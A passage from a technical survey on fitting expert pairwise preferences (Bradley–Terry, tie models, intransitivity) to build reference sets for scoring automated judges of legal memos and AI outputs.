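Han and colleagues state the exact condition under which, and only under which, the likelihood has a single finite maximum. However the outputs are split into two groups, each group must contain an output that has beaten one in the other group. An output that has won all its comparisons breaks this condition. Raising its score always makes the data more likely, so its score goes to infinity.

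This problem arises easily with small expert references. Suppose one lawyer compares three memos in all three pairs, once each and without ties. There are eight possible sets of answers. In six of them, the memos have a clear order and the top one never loses, so there are no finite scores. The other two are cycles, for which the model gives all three memos the same score. One lawyer's comparisons can show an order, but researchers need to pool several lawyers' comparisons, as Yang and colleagues did, to estimate how far apart the memos are in quality.

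Newman solves this by adding a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing the data. The prior treats every chance of beating an average output, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. This affects the fit in the same way as giving each output one extra win and one extra loss against an average opponent. An output that won 5 of 5 comparisons against average opponents would then have odds of 6 to 1 instead of infinity. The prior may influence the order of outputs with perfect records more than the experts' judgments do.

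Comparisons must also link all the outputs. If experts compare outputs only within the same task, adding 10 to every score in one task does not change the model's predictions for those comparisons. A latent score of 1.5 for an indemnification clause and 0.5 for a set of jury questions therefore does not show that the clause is better.

Comparisons across tasks would connect the scores from different tasks. Sun and colleagues found that, for reward models, comparing responses to different prompts improved the results, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. But the annotators in that study were other reward models, which can score any response to any prompt, whereas a lawyer may have no clear sense of what it means for a clause to be better than a set of jury questions.

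### How many comparisons are enough

If two outputs have been compared n times and one wins with probability p, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly

standard error = 1 / √(n p (1 − p)).

For the 8-of-10 and 7-of-10 results, the standard errors are 0.79 and 0.69. Errors accumulate along a chain, so the standard error of the gap between A and C is √(0.79² + 0.69²) = 1.05. The prediction that A beats C 90 percent of the time has a 95 percent interval from 54 to 99 percent. With 100 comparisons of each of the first two pairs, the interval would narrow to 83–95 percent.

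Comparisons between closely matched outputs provide the most information about the size of the gap between their scores. One comparison carries information p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given output wins. This is 0.25 for evenly matched outputs but about 0.01 when one wins 99 percent of the time, so measuring the larger gap equally precisely would take about 25 times as many comparisons. For this reason, Thurstone warned in 1927 that researchers should not give win rates of 99 and 55 percent equal weight. Researchers who want only the order can ignore the problem, because a 99 percent win rate makes it clear which output ranks higher.

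Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum number of comparisons for a set of N outputs, which grows in proportion to N log N if the pairs are random. Going from 50 outputs to 100 multiplies this minimum by about 2.4, while the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples. The result doesn't give the number of comparisons needed for a particular set of 50 memos, which depends on how close the memos are in quality.

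*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site's operators chose which pairs of models to compare when they had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. They favored pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. They then weighted each vote in inverse proportion to its pair's chance of selection, so that the final scores would reflect all pairs equally. They calculated margins of error with a "sandwich" formula that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but most expert references are too small to rely on that guarantee.

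The site's rankings also allow for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose score intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals may share a rank. Researchers could apply the same rule to an expert reference by scoring an overseer only on pairs whose intervals don't overlap, but this would exclude the close pairs, which are the hardest test of an overseer.

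### From uncertain scores to an uncertain overseer

Suppose the fitted gap between two outputs is as large as its standard error. The fitted order then has about an 84 percent chance of being right, if nothing else is known about the outputs. If the reference is right with probability q and an overseer with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

measured accuracy = a q + (1 − a)(1 − q).

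With q at 0.84, overseers with true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent would have measured accuracies of 77 and 70 percent, so the gap between them would shrink from 10 points to 7. But if an overseer makes the same mistakes as the experts, such as favoring long memos, its measured accuracy can be too high.

Researchers can estimate how much this uncertainty matters with a bootstrap, which Chiang and colleagues tried for the Arena scores. Researchers would draw a random sample of the comparisons with replacement, refit the scores, score both overseers against the new order and record the difference. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences shows whether one overseer is reliably ahead. When each expert has judged many pairs, researchers should sample experts instead of individual comparisons and include all of each sampled expert's judgments, because one person's judgments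 tend to reflect the same habits.

### Raw preferences or the fitted order

Researchers can score an overseer against each preference the experts stated or against the order of the fitted scores. In the version of the example where A beat C in 9 of 10 comparisons, the fitted order is A, B, C.

| Overseer's order | Matches with 30 raw preferences | Matches with fitted order |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 24 (80%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
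| A, C, B | 20 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| B, A, C | 18 (60%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

An overseer that ranks the memos consistently can match at most 80 percent of the raw preferences, because the experts contradicted one another on the rest. A score of 80 percent may therefore look mediocre to anyone who doesn't know it is the maximum. On the other hand, the raw preferences reflect how strongly the experts felt. Swapping A and B lowers the score against them more than swapping B and C does, while both mistakes count equally against the fitted order.

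The fitted order removes much of the noise and can rank pairs that nobody compared, but it can also contradict the experts' majority preference. Suppose experts compare three memos and prefer A to B in 6 of 10 comparisons, A to C in 6 of 10, and B to C in all 10. A is preferred to each of the others, but B has more wins in total, 14 to A's 12. When all pairs have the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by total wins, so it puts B first and gives it a 58 percent chance of being preferred to A. An overseer that prefers A to B therefore agrees with most of the experts who compared the two memos but is wrong according to the fitted order.

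If an overseer has to choose between two outputs that several experts have compared, the experts' majority choice is the more direct reference. The fitted order is more useful when comparisons are sparse or the overseer has to rank a whole set, provided the Bradley–Terry model fits reasonably well.

### Versions of the same thing

Chatbot Arena has enough votes for a strict test of the rule that log-odds add up. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes on 129 AI models to ask whether it holds for close relatives, such as two dated versions of one model. They multiplied the score gap by a factor k,

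log-odds = k (s_i − s_j),

with k set to 1 for unrelated models. A k above 1 means that voters separate the pair more decisively than the scores predict. The estimates were 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. All three 95 percent intervals lay above 1.

For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of the votes that picked a winner, but their results against the same other models implied only 60.3 percent. The estimate for versions depends on how researchers handle ties, which are more common between related models. It falls to 1.21 in a statistical model that includes ties as a separate outcome. A newer and much smaller set of votes from 2025 pointed the same way but was less conclusive.

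One explanation is Thurstone's r, the correlation between the errors for two outputs. When two outputs share most of their features, a judge's reactions to those features cancel out, so the comparison depends on the few details that differ. If errors for unrelated models are uncorrelated, a k of 1.37 corresponds to an r of about 0.47, well above the zero that Thurstone assumed for complex specimens.

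Overseers often have to compare near-identical outputs, such as a memo and its revision or two answers from the same AI system. If the Arena pattern applies to them, scores inferred from comparisons with other outputs would make these pairs look more evenly matched than they are. The factor k widens the gap between two scores without reversing it, so the correct order stays the same. Adding it to the Arena scores moved models by at most three places. But the scores could mislead a researcher who uses them to predict how often experts would agree, perhaps to set a ceiling for the overseer or to discard pairs as toss-ups. The researcher might then discard a pair on which experts have a clear preference.

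There is little evidence that the pattern applies to single outputs. Bakshi and colleagues looked for it in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. For two summaries from the same model, k was 1.17, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24. But k was only 1.02 in the dataset's training portion, and summaries with more similar meanings were separated less decisively, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Bakshi and colleagues called the result inconclusive.

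The Arena pattern may also come partly from pooling votes across prompts. Related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which could make their overall results depart from the Bradley–Terry model even if it held for every individual prompt. In a separate experiment, AI judges chose among three answers, and a near-copy took votes mainly from the answer it resembled. This effect was clear when the team pooled the prompts but small and uncertain within individual prompts.

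Direct comparisons avoid the problem. In simulations based on the Arena results, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two related models to within 3 points, whereas votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many were added. Collecting 260 expert judgments of one pair is seldom practical, since it would take more than eight hours at the lawyers' median of 1.92 minutes each.

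### Giving some judges more weight

The basic model treats all judges as equally reliable. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose an extension called BT-σ, in which each judge k has a noise level σ_k:

log-odds for judge k = (s_i − s_j) / σ_k.

If one output scores 1 point above another, a judge with noise level σ_k = 0.5 prefers it 88 percent of the time, while a judge with σ_k = 2 prefers it only 62 percent of the time. The fitting procedure jointly estimates all the scores and noise levels without an answer key. Judges whose preferences closely follow the common scores get a low σ_k and more influence.

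The researchers tested the method on eight small AI judges, using the probabilities the judges gave for each preference. They correlated each method's ranking with human ratings on SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries.

| Method of combining the judges | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.452 |
| Bradley–Terry, choices only | 0.473 |
| Bradley–Terry, probabilities | 0.494 |
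| BT-σ, probabilities | 0.505 |

Modeling reliability brought a real but small gain. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 alone, so the whole panel was hardly better than its strongest member. The noise levels helped identify good judges, since those with lower levels generally agreed better with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.72). A version that uses only choices, which is what most experts provide, also improved on ordinary Bradley–Terry and did particularly well on conversations, where the judges were less consistent.

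Qian and colleagues point out that BT-σ would not detect a bias shared by a consistent majority. This is a serious concern for an expert reference. In JudgmentBench, the most senior lawyers followed the intended order less often than their juniors. BT-σ would probably treat them as noisy and reduce their influence, even if they departed from that order because longer memos impressed them less. The model has only one set of scores, so it cannot represent two groups of experts with different standards.

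### Getting the order right without the model

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which output has the higher score. Sun and colleagues argue similarly that a reward model used to pick the best response needs only order consistency, meaning that its scores must rise, by any amount, whenever true quality rises. The Bradley–Terry model has this property, but so do other methods.

Their alternative treats the two responses in each pair separately. They label one "won" and the other "lost", train an ordinary classifier to predict the label of a single response, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. In more than 12,000 training runs, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry reward models at picking the best of 500 responses. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the preferences were wrong.

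The result is surprising because the simulated annotators made mistakes at exactly the rates that a Bradley–Terry model assumes, which should have favored that model. Human experts disagree often enough to suggest error rates well above 10 percent. But reward models learn from the text of thousands of responses, most of which appear in only one comparison. An output's share of wins is the nearest equivalent to the classifier's score in a small expert reference, and it is misleading if some outputs faced weaker opponents.

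Researchers who score overseers only by pairwise accuracy can therefore use any method that recovers the experts' order. They need a model such as Bradley–Terry when the distances between scores matter, for example if an overseer should lose more credit for preferring a much worse memo than for preferring a slightly worse one.

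## Ties and forced choices

The Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes per comparison, so it cannot represent an expert's judgment that two memos are equally good. The specialists who compared Chinese paintings could declare a tie, while the lawyers in JudgmentBench had to pick a winner. Whether a tie option improves a reference depends on what experts mean by a tie.

### What a tie can mean

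Two outputs may be equal in quality, for instance because they say the same thing in a different format. One may be better by less than the expert can see. Each may have strengths that offset the other's, as when one memo is thorough and the other is clear. Or the task may be so easy that both outputs pass. (When both outputs are bad, a tie also hides the fact that neither may be fit for use.)

If two outputs are equal, a forced choice adds random noise at best, and it adds bias if the judge decides on something irrelevant. Offering a tie option doesn't guarantee that judges will use it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also had source labels and other signs of citation. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the citation signs 85.8 percent of the time, even though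 it could have called a tie.

Forced choices can recover a real difference that is hard to see. If each expert would pick the better of two memos 55 percent of the time, the majority of 17 independent choices would be right about 66 percent of the time. If all 17 experts called a tie instead, that information would be lost.

Offsetting strengths differ from a tie between equals because a forced choice makes each expert decide which strength matters more. Each expert may give the same answer every time while the panel as a whole splits evenly, as it would if every expert had tossed a coin. Asking the same experts again would show whether their choices are consistent or random. Another test is to improve one memo slightly. If experts can see the improvement, it should break a tie between equals, but an expert torn between thoroughness and clarity may still be torn.

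On an easy task, a forced choice shifts experts' attention to things like style. If two indemnification clauses both do what the client needs, experts who have to choose will choose based on wording, and an overseer will lose credit for preferring the other clause.

Encouraging ties can also lead judges to miss real differences. In 100 of Zhao and colleagues' pairs, both answers were correct, but only one had citations, and that one omitted or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. Stricter instructions to ignore citations stopped the AI judges from choosing the weaker answer, but also led them to call ties on pairs with a real difference. Their accuracy stayed at 93 percent or more when one answer was wrong, so a test containing only obvious errors would not have revealed the problem. When a separate step removed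 the citations before the comparison, the judges chose the complete answer at least 96.5 percent of the time.

### Picking a winner without a clear difference

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare a pair of good answers to each of 29 questions. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, in random order, and also rated each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The average ratings of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still usually picked a winner, but on average 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair.

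Consistency varied widely between questions. Each judge had 8 questions out of 29 on which more than 20 percent of its verdicts differed from its most common one. The highest rate was 56 percent, which was possible only because the judges could also call a tie. But GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. Chance can't explain that consistency. The judges may have seen differences that their ratings did not record, since most ratings were above 9, or they may have had a consistent bias. GPT-4o-mini favored the answer labeled A on 21 questions, perhaps because of its position or because GPT-4o-mini had written it.

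On average, the majority of 11 repeated verdicts had a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of all 50. Setting the judges to their least random mode cut the flip rates to 2.8 and 7.9 percent. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, and both judges are small, older models from one company, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current judges flip on ordinary pairs.

Landesberg found that choices between equally rated answers can be quite informative. When GPT-5 rated answers separately from 0 to 100, it gave both answers the same rating in 59.8 percent of 7,000 pairs, but when it compared them directly, it called a tie in only 3.9 percent. On the 3,662 pairs where its ratings were equal but the reference favored one answer, the direct comparison was right 78.5 percent of the time. Accuracy rose from 66.3 percent when the reference difference was small to 94.1 percent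 when it was large. Equal ratings are therefore weak evidence that a judge sees no difference, though even a confident choice is weak evidence that a difference exists. Repeated comparisons and an independent reference can help determine whether the judge sees a difference and whether it is real.

### Fitting scores to ties

Researchers who let experts call ties must choose how to handle those ties when fitting scores. They can drop the ties, count each as half a win for both outputs, or use a model that treats a tie as a third outcome.

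Suppose experts compare two memos 100 times, and A wins 50 times, B wins 20 times and they tie 30 times. Without the ties, A's odds are 50 to 20, which gives a score gap of 0.92. Counting each tie as half a win for each memo makes the odds 65 to 35 and shrinks the gap to 0.62. For another pair with 5 wins, 93 ties and 2 losses, dropping the ties also gives a gap of 0.92, although experts could hardly tell the memos apart, while counting them as half-wins gives a gap of 0.06.

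Rao and Kupper's 1967 model explains ties by a limit to what judges can perceive. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe its reasoning. A judge sees the difference between two outputs with some random error and calls a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold, α. With strengths π = e^s, as before,

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + e^α π_B)

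P(B wins) = π_B / (π_B + e^α π_A),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When α is zero, there are no ties and the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. Glenn and David had added a similar threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes.

Davidson's 1970 model starts from a different requirement. Among comparisons that produce a winner, the odds should still be π_A to π_B, as they are in the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper's model does not have this property. Davidson gives a tie a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

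P(A wins) = π_A / [π_A + π_B + δ√(π_A π_B)]

P(tie) = δ√(π_A π_B) / [π_A + π_B + δ√(π_A π_B)].

The tie parameter δ sets how common ties are. Two equally strong outputs tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), which is one-third when δ is 1.

Suppose A's score is 1 point above B's and δ is 1. If B's score is set to zero, A has a strength of 2.718 and B has a strength of 1, and the tie has a weight of √2.718 = 1.649. The three weights add up to 5.367. A wins about 51 percent of the time (2.718/5.367), the experts tie the two about 31 percent of the time, and A loses about 19 percent of the time. A wins 73 percent of the comparisons that aren't ties, the same share the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a gap of 1.

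The next table compares the models when equally good outputs tie one-third of the time in both (δ = 1 and α = 0.69).

| Score gap | Davidson: win / tie / loss | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1 | 51% / 31% / 19% | 58% / 27% / 16% |
| 3 | 79% / 18% / 4% | 91% / 7% / 2% |

Rao and Kupper's model predicts few ties between outputs that differ greatly in quality, which suits ties that occur because raters can't perceive small differences. Davidson's model allows more ties between such unequal outputs, which may suit easy tasks that even a weak system can pass. The same score gap has a different meaning in each model, so gaps fitted with one are not comparable to gaps fitted with the other.

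Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that if every output is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks the outputs in the same order as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of δ. Counting ties as half-wins then differs from Davidson's model only in the distances it gives between outputs. Dropping ties can change the order, because it leaves some pairs with fewer comparisons than others.

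How ties are treated also matters in training. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Developers often discard pairs of similar quality, and Chen, Yang and colleagues found that adding such pairs as if they had clear winners made the trained models worse. Labeling the pairs as ties and using either three-outcome model avoided this decline.

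### Draws that depend on the prompt

All these models treat a tie as evidence that two scores are close. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questioned this assumption for AI systems on Chatbot Arena. It used about 160,000 comparisons from three sets of votes, which covered text models, search agents and models that process images. Draws made up 30 to 40 percent of each set.

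The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They tested four rating systems, including Elo and an online version of Bradley–Terry. In these systems, a draw normally moves the two models' ratings closer together. Ignoring draws in the updates improved prediction by about 1 to 3 percent in relative terms, even though the predicted results still included draws. For example, the online Bradley–Terry system's accuracy on search agents rose from 46.3 to 47.3 percent. Leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from making fewer updates.

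To find out where draws came from, the team had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 percent more likely than average on the easiest prompts and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between two models' ratings made little difference, except that draws were slightly rarer when the gap was very large. If a strong and a weak model both correctly name the capital of France, the draw gives almost no evidence about which is stronger, but the rating update still lowers the stronger model's rating.

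Other evidence does link ties to closeness between models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 percent across pairs of models, rising to 21.1 percent for pairs whose decided votes split almost evenly. Bakshi and colleagues also found more ties between closely related models. Both explanations may be partly true, and draws may still carry information about strength even though the gains in prediction were small.

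If two memos for an easy task are equally good, a tie is the right expert verdict on them, and an overseer should reach it too. But the tie is misleading if researchers take it to mean that the systems that wrote the memos are equally capable. A separate value of δ for each task would reduce this problem, because the model could attribute more of the ties on easy tasks to the tasks themselves.

### Giving an overseer credit for ties

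Researchers also need a rule for ties when they score the overseer. Many measures in machine translation either left out pairs that the human experts had tied or gave no credit for predicting the tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, argued that this wastes information, since professional translators' error scores were equal for up to 53 percent of pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error. They proposed a form of pairwise accuracy that covers every pair:

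accuracy = (C + T_both) / (C + D + T_experts + T_overseer + T_both).

C is the number of pairs that the overseer and the experts put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T_both is the number of pairs that both tie. T_experts is the number that only the experts tie, and T_overseer is the number that only the overseer ties. Ties by only one side count as errors.

In this invented example, Overseer P scores memos from 0 to 100 and never gives two the same score. Overseer Q uses the experts' seven-point scale.

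| Memo | Experts | Overseer P | Overseer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 84 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 78 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 70 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 66 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 40 | 5 |

The experts tie three of the ten pairs: A and B, A and C, and B and C. P orders the other seven correctly but misses all three ties. Q gets the three ties right and orders six of the other seven correctly, but it ties D and E, which the experts rate two points apart.

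| Scoring rule | Overseer P | Overseer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out pairs that either side ties | 100% | 100% |
| Leave out expert ties; overseer ties are errors | 100% | 86% |
| Leave out expert ties; overseer ties are half right | 100% | 93% |
| Deutsch and colleagues' accuracy, without a margin | 70% | 90% |

An overseer that never declares a tie has an advantage when the rule leaves out the experts' ties, but loses a point for each of those ties when the rule counts them. Rules that treat every overseer tie as an error also reward guessing. If Q tossed a coin between D and E, its expected score under the second rule would rise from 86 to 93 percent. Deutsch and colleagues saw the same effect in real data when breaking ties at random raised one translation metric's correlation from −0.46 to about 0.15.

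Leaving out ties can also inflate the score of an overseer that declares many. With ties left out, Landesberg's judge agreed with the reference on 75.2 percent of pairs when it rated answers separately and 81.1 percent when it compared them. When ties counted as half right, the figures were 60.5 and 80.6 percent, which widened the gap from about 6 points to about 20.

### Calibrating a margin

Deutsch and colleagues' accuracy measure would be unfair to P on its own, because P's scale is so fine that two memos rarely get exactly the same score. Their remedy, tie calibration, treats two outputs as tied whenever the overseer's scores differ by no more than a margin, ε. Researchers try every score difference in the data as ε and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.

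For P, a margin of 4 ties only C and D, which the experts separate, so accuracy falls to 60 percent. A margin of 6 also ties A and B, as the experts do, and brings accuracy back to 70 percent. A margin of 8 ties B and C as well and raises accuracy to 80 percent, the highest P reaches at any margin. Q's best margin is zero, because a margin of 1 would tie all five memos, so Q stays at 90 percent. Calibration therefore halves the gap between P and Q from 20 points to 10. A gap remains because P still puts A well ahead of C.

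An overseer that ties every pair is a useful baseline because its accuracy equals the experts' tie rate. In Deutsch and colleagues' tests on English-to-German translations, this baseline was 53.4 percent accurate, while the best automated metric reached only 60.5 percent after calibration. Reports of an overseer's accuracy should therefore include the experts' tie rate.

The best margin for one set of outputs may be wrong for another. For Chinese-to-English translation, margins did not transfer well between data from 2021, when experts' scores tied in 23 percent of pairs, and data from 2022, when they tied in 41 percent. Deutsch and colleagues therefore calibrate each metric on the test data itself and argue that this is fair because every metric is treated the same way.

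Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, found that using a margin to count close scores as ties still favors metrics with fine scales. A margin can gradually add ties to a fine-grained metric's scores, but it can't remove ties from a coarse metric's scores. The team added tiny random noise to the scores of a coarse metric based on GPT-4. The noise broke ties at random without reordering different scores, so it added no information about the translations. Yet in a version of the data without expert ties, the noisy copy ranked second among the metrics tested, while the original ranked second to last. Choosing the margin on separate data did not solve the problem, because the rankings then depended on how similar the tie rates were in the two sets.

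The measure also ignores the size of differences. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared automated metrics with two new rounds in which experts rescored the same English-to-German translations. Under accuracy with tie calibration, the expert rounds ranked only fifth and eighth, behind several automated metrics. The paper instead correlates the overseer's score differences, sᵢ − sⱼ, with the experts' differences, eᵢ − eⱼ, using only pairs from the same task. This put the expert rounds first and second. In the example above, the correlation is 0.94 for P and 0.92 for Q, so Q no longer leads. The method is sensitive to extreme scores, and it needs experts to say how large each difference is, which a plain preference does not show.

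### Ties that come from the scale

Experts who give absolute ratings create ties without ever being asked whether two outputs are equal. If an expert gives the share p_k of all outputs the rating k, two randomly chosen outputs receive the same rating with probability

tie rate = p₁² + p₂² + … + p₇².

An expert who used all seven steps of the scale equally often would tie 14 percent of pairs. One who gave 60 percent of outputs a 6, 30 percent a 5 and 10 percent a 4 would tie 46 percent. Observed tie rates also vary widely. *BayesJudge* (2026) converted individual SummEval ratings into comparisons and found ties in 15.9 percent of experts' judgments and 13.9 percent of crowd workers'. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024), human ratings tied in 55.7 percent of pairs on average.

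Researchers who turn ratings into pairs therefore face the same choice of scoring rule as those who collect preferences. They also know less about what each tie means, because a coarse scale can hide a preference. Averaging several experts' ratings removes most exact ties, but it also ranks items on trivial differences. An average of 5.67 ranks above one of 5.33 even if changing one expert's rating by one point would make them equal.

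A margin can help here too, though its exact size may matter little. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which compares reconstructions of scientific figures, an automated judge matched people's choices 46.7 percent of the time when its scores differed by less than two points and 87.0 percent when they differed by more than ten. Treating small differences as ties hardly changed agreement over all three possible verdicts, which was 51.2 percent with no margin, 52.6 percent with a two-point margin and 50.9 percent with a five-point margin.

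A margin of any size can produce verdicts that don't fit into a single ranking. For example, if the margin is half a point and three memos have average ratings of 6.0, 5.6 and 5.2, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third.

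## Intransitive preferences

Comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No scores can reproduce these intransitive preferences, because C would have to score both higher and lower than A. An overseer that gives each output one score can therefore match at most two of the three verdicts. Whether the overseer should lose credit for the third depends on what caused the cycle.

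### Noise in close comparisons

If three memos are equally good and an expert in effect tosses a coin for each pair, the three answers will form a cycle 25 percent of the time. Small differences in quality hardly lower this rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate is 22 percent if the expert prefers each memo to the next-best one 60 percent of the time. It falls to 11 percent if that preference holds 75 percent of the time, and to 2 percent at 90 percent.

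### One judge with shifting criteria

People can also produce cycles without choosing at random. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered participants a series of gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. The chances looked almost the same for neighboring gambles, so some participants chose the larger prize. For the two gambles at the ends of the series, the difference in chances was obvious, and the same participants chose the better chance. Tversky had selected participants who seemed prone to this pattern, so the experiment shows that such cycles occur but not how often.

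An expert could do the same with memos. Suppose a lawyer chooses the more accurate of two memos if their accuracy differs by at least 2 points, and otherwise chooses the clearer one.

| Memo | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 5 |

The lawyer prefers A to B and B to C for clarity, but C to A for accuracy, and would give the same answers every time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes using such cycles to measure how consistent an annotator is, but makes an exception for criteria as general as overall quality. If an annotator attends to different aspects in different pairs, a cycle is not strictly a failure of consistency.

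### Consistent experts, cyclic majority

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a group's majority preferences can cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking. This can happen, for example, when three experts rank three memos and one expert judges by accuracy, another by completeness and the third by clarity.

| Expert's criterion | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
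|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Completeness | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Clarity | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A (2–1) | B (2–1) | C (2–1) |

Each memo has three wins and three losses, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50 percent win rate for every pair. An overseer that ranks the memos A, B, C matches two of the three majority verdicts, while one that ranks them C, B, A matches one. The first overseer appears twice as accurate, but it agrees with five of the nine individual preferences and the second agrees with four.

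Averaged ratings never form a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. If each expert gives the three memos a 6, a 4 and a 2, but in different orders, every memo can average 4. The averages would be the same if every expert had rated every memo 4, so they hide the disagreement unless researchers also report the spread.

The order of the averages can also depend on how experts use the scale. If the accuracy expert uses ratings of 7, 4 and 1 while the other two use 5, 4 and 3, the averages are 4.7 for A, 4.0 for B and 3.3 for C. This order matches the accuracy expert's ranking and puts A well above C, even though two of the three experts prefer C to A.

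Majority cycles should be less common than cycles from coin tosses. If three experts each rank three memos at random, the chance of a cycle is only one in 18. But conflicting criteria make cycles more likely. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures as voters on which of two AI models was better and found that cycles were widespread once the measures covered both accuracy and efficiency.

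Cycles can trap a system that repeatedly revises its work to improve it. *TAME* (2026) describes three outputs with the same average score, each of which beats another in two of three categories. A system that accepts every revision preferred in most categories would switch among the three outputs forever without improving the average.

### Rates among people

There is little evidence on experts, and the closest comes from judgments of search results. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, cite a test in which six trained judges' preferences were transitive in 99 percent of triples. They repeated the test with crowd workers, who compared 12 web pages for each of 12 search queries. At least three workers judged each pair, and the researchers combined their votes.

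When workers had to choose a winner, 96 percent of triples were transitive, compared with only 75 percent when they could call a tie. When ties were allowed, 98 percent of triples without a tie were still transitive, but only 32 percent of those with two or more ties were. As with a margin for ties, small differences could add up. Workers often saw no difference between A and B or between B and C, but did see one between A and C.

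Amidei calculates that random answers are transitive 75 percent of the time when judges must choose and 48 percent when they can call a tie. Adjusting for chance in the same way as for agreement rates gives 0.84 for the workers' forced choices and 0.52 for their choices with ties. Forced choices still score higher, but their 96 percent is less impressive given the 75 percent baseline.

In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), people's preferences between short arguments were transitive in 96.2 percent of 892 triples. Neither this study nor the search studies tested specialists on long professional documents. The lawyers' preferences in JudgmentBench form about 510 complete triples, which could be used to calculate a transitivity rate for specialists.

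### Rates among AI judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three AI models' responses to the same instructions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave each response.

Their first measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three verdicts don't fit any ranking. A preference between 47.5 and 52.5 percent counts as a tie, so this measure includes inconsistent ties as well as cycles. They also calculated it without the tie rule, which leaves only cycles.

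| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie rule | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Lower two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Upper two close | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much less consistent with the tie rule, whichever models were compared. But cycles were rare for both judges, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, did not clearly have more of them.

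The second measure also detects inconsistencies too small to reverse a verdict, where the judge's preferences form no cycle but still don't fit one set of Bradley–Terry scores. Xu and colleagues predict each pair's probability from the other two, then average how far the three predictions are from the judge's actual probabilities. This deviation rose from 0.112 to 0.143 for GPT-4-Turbo as the models became closer, and stayed around 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

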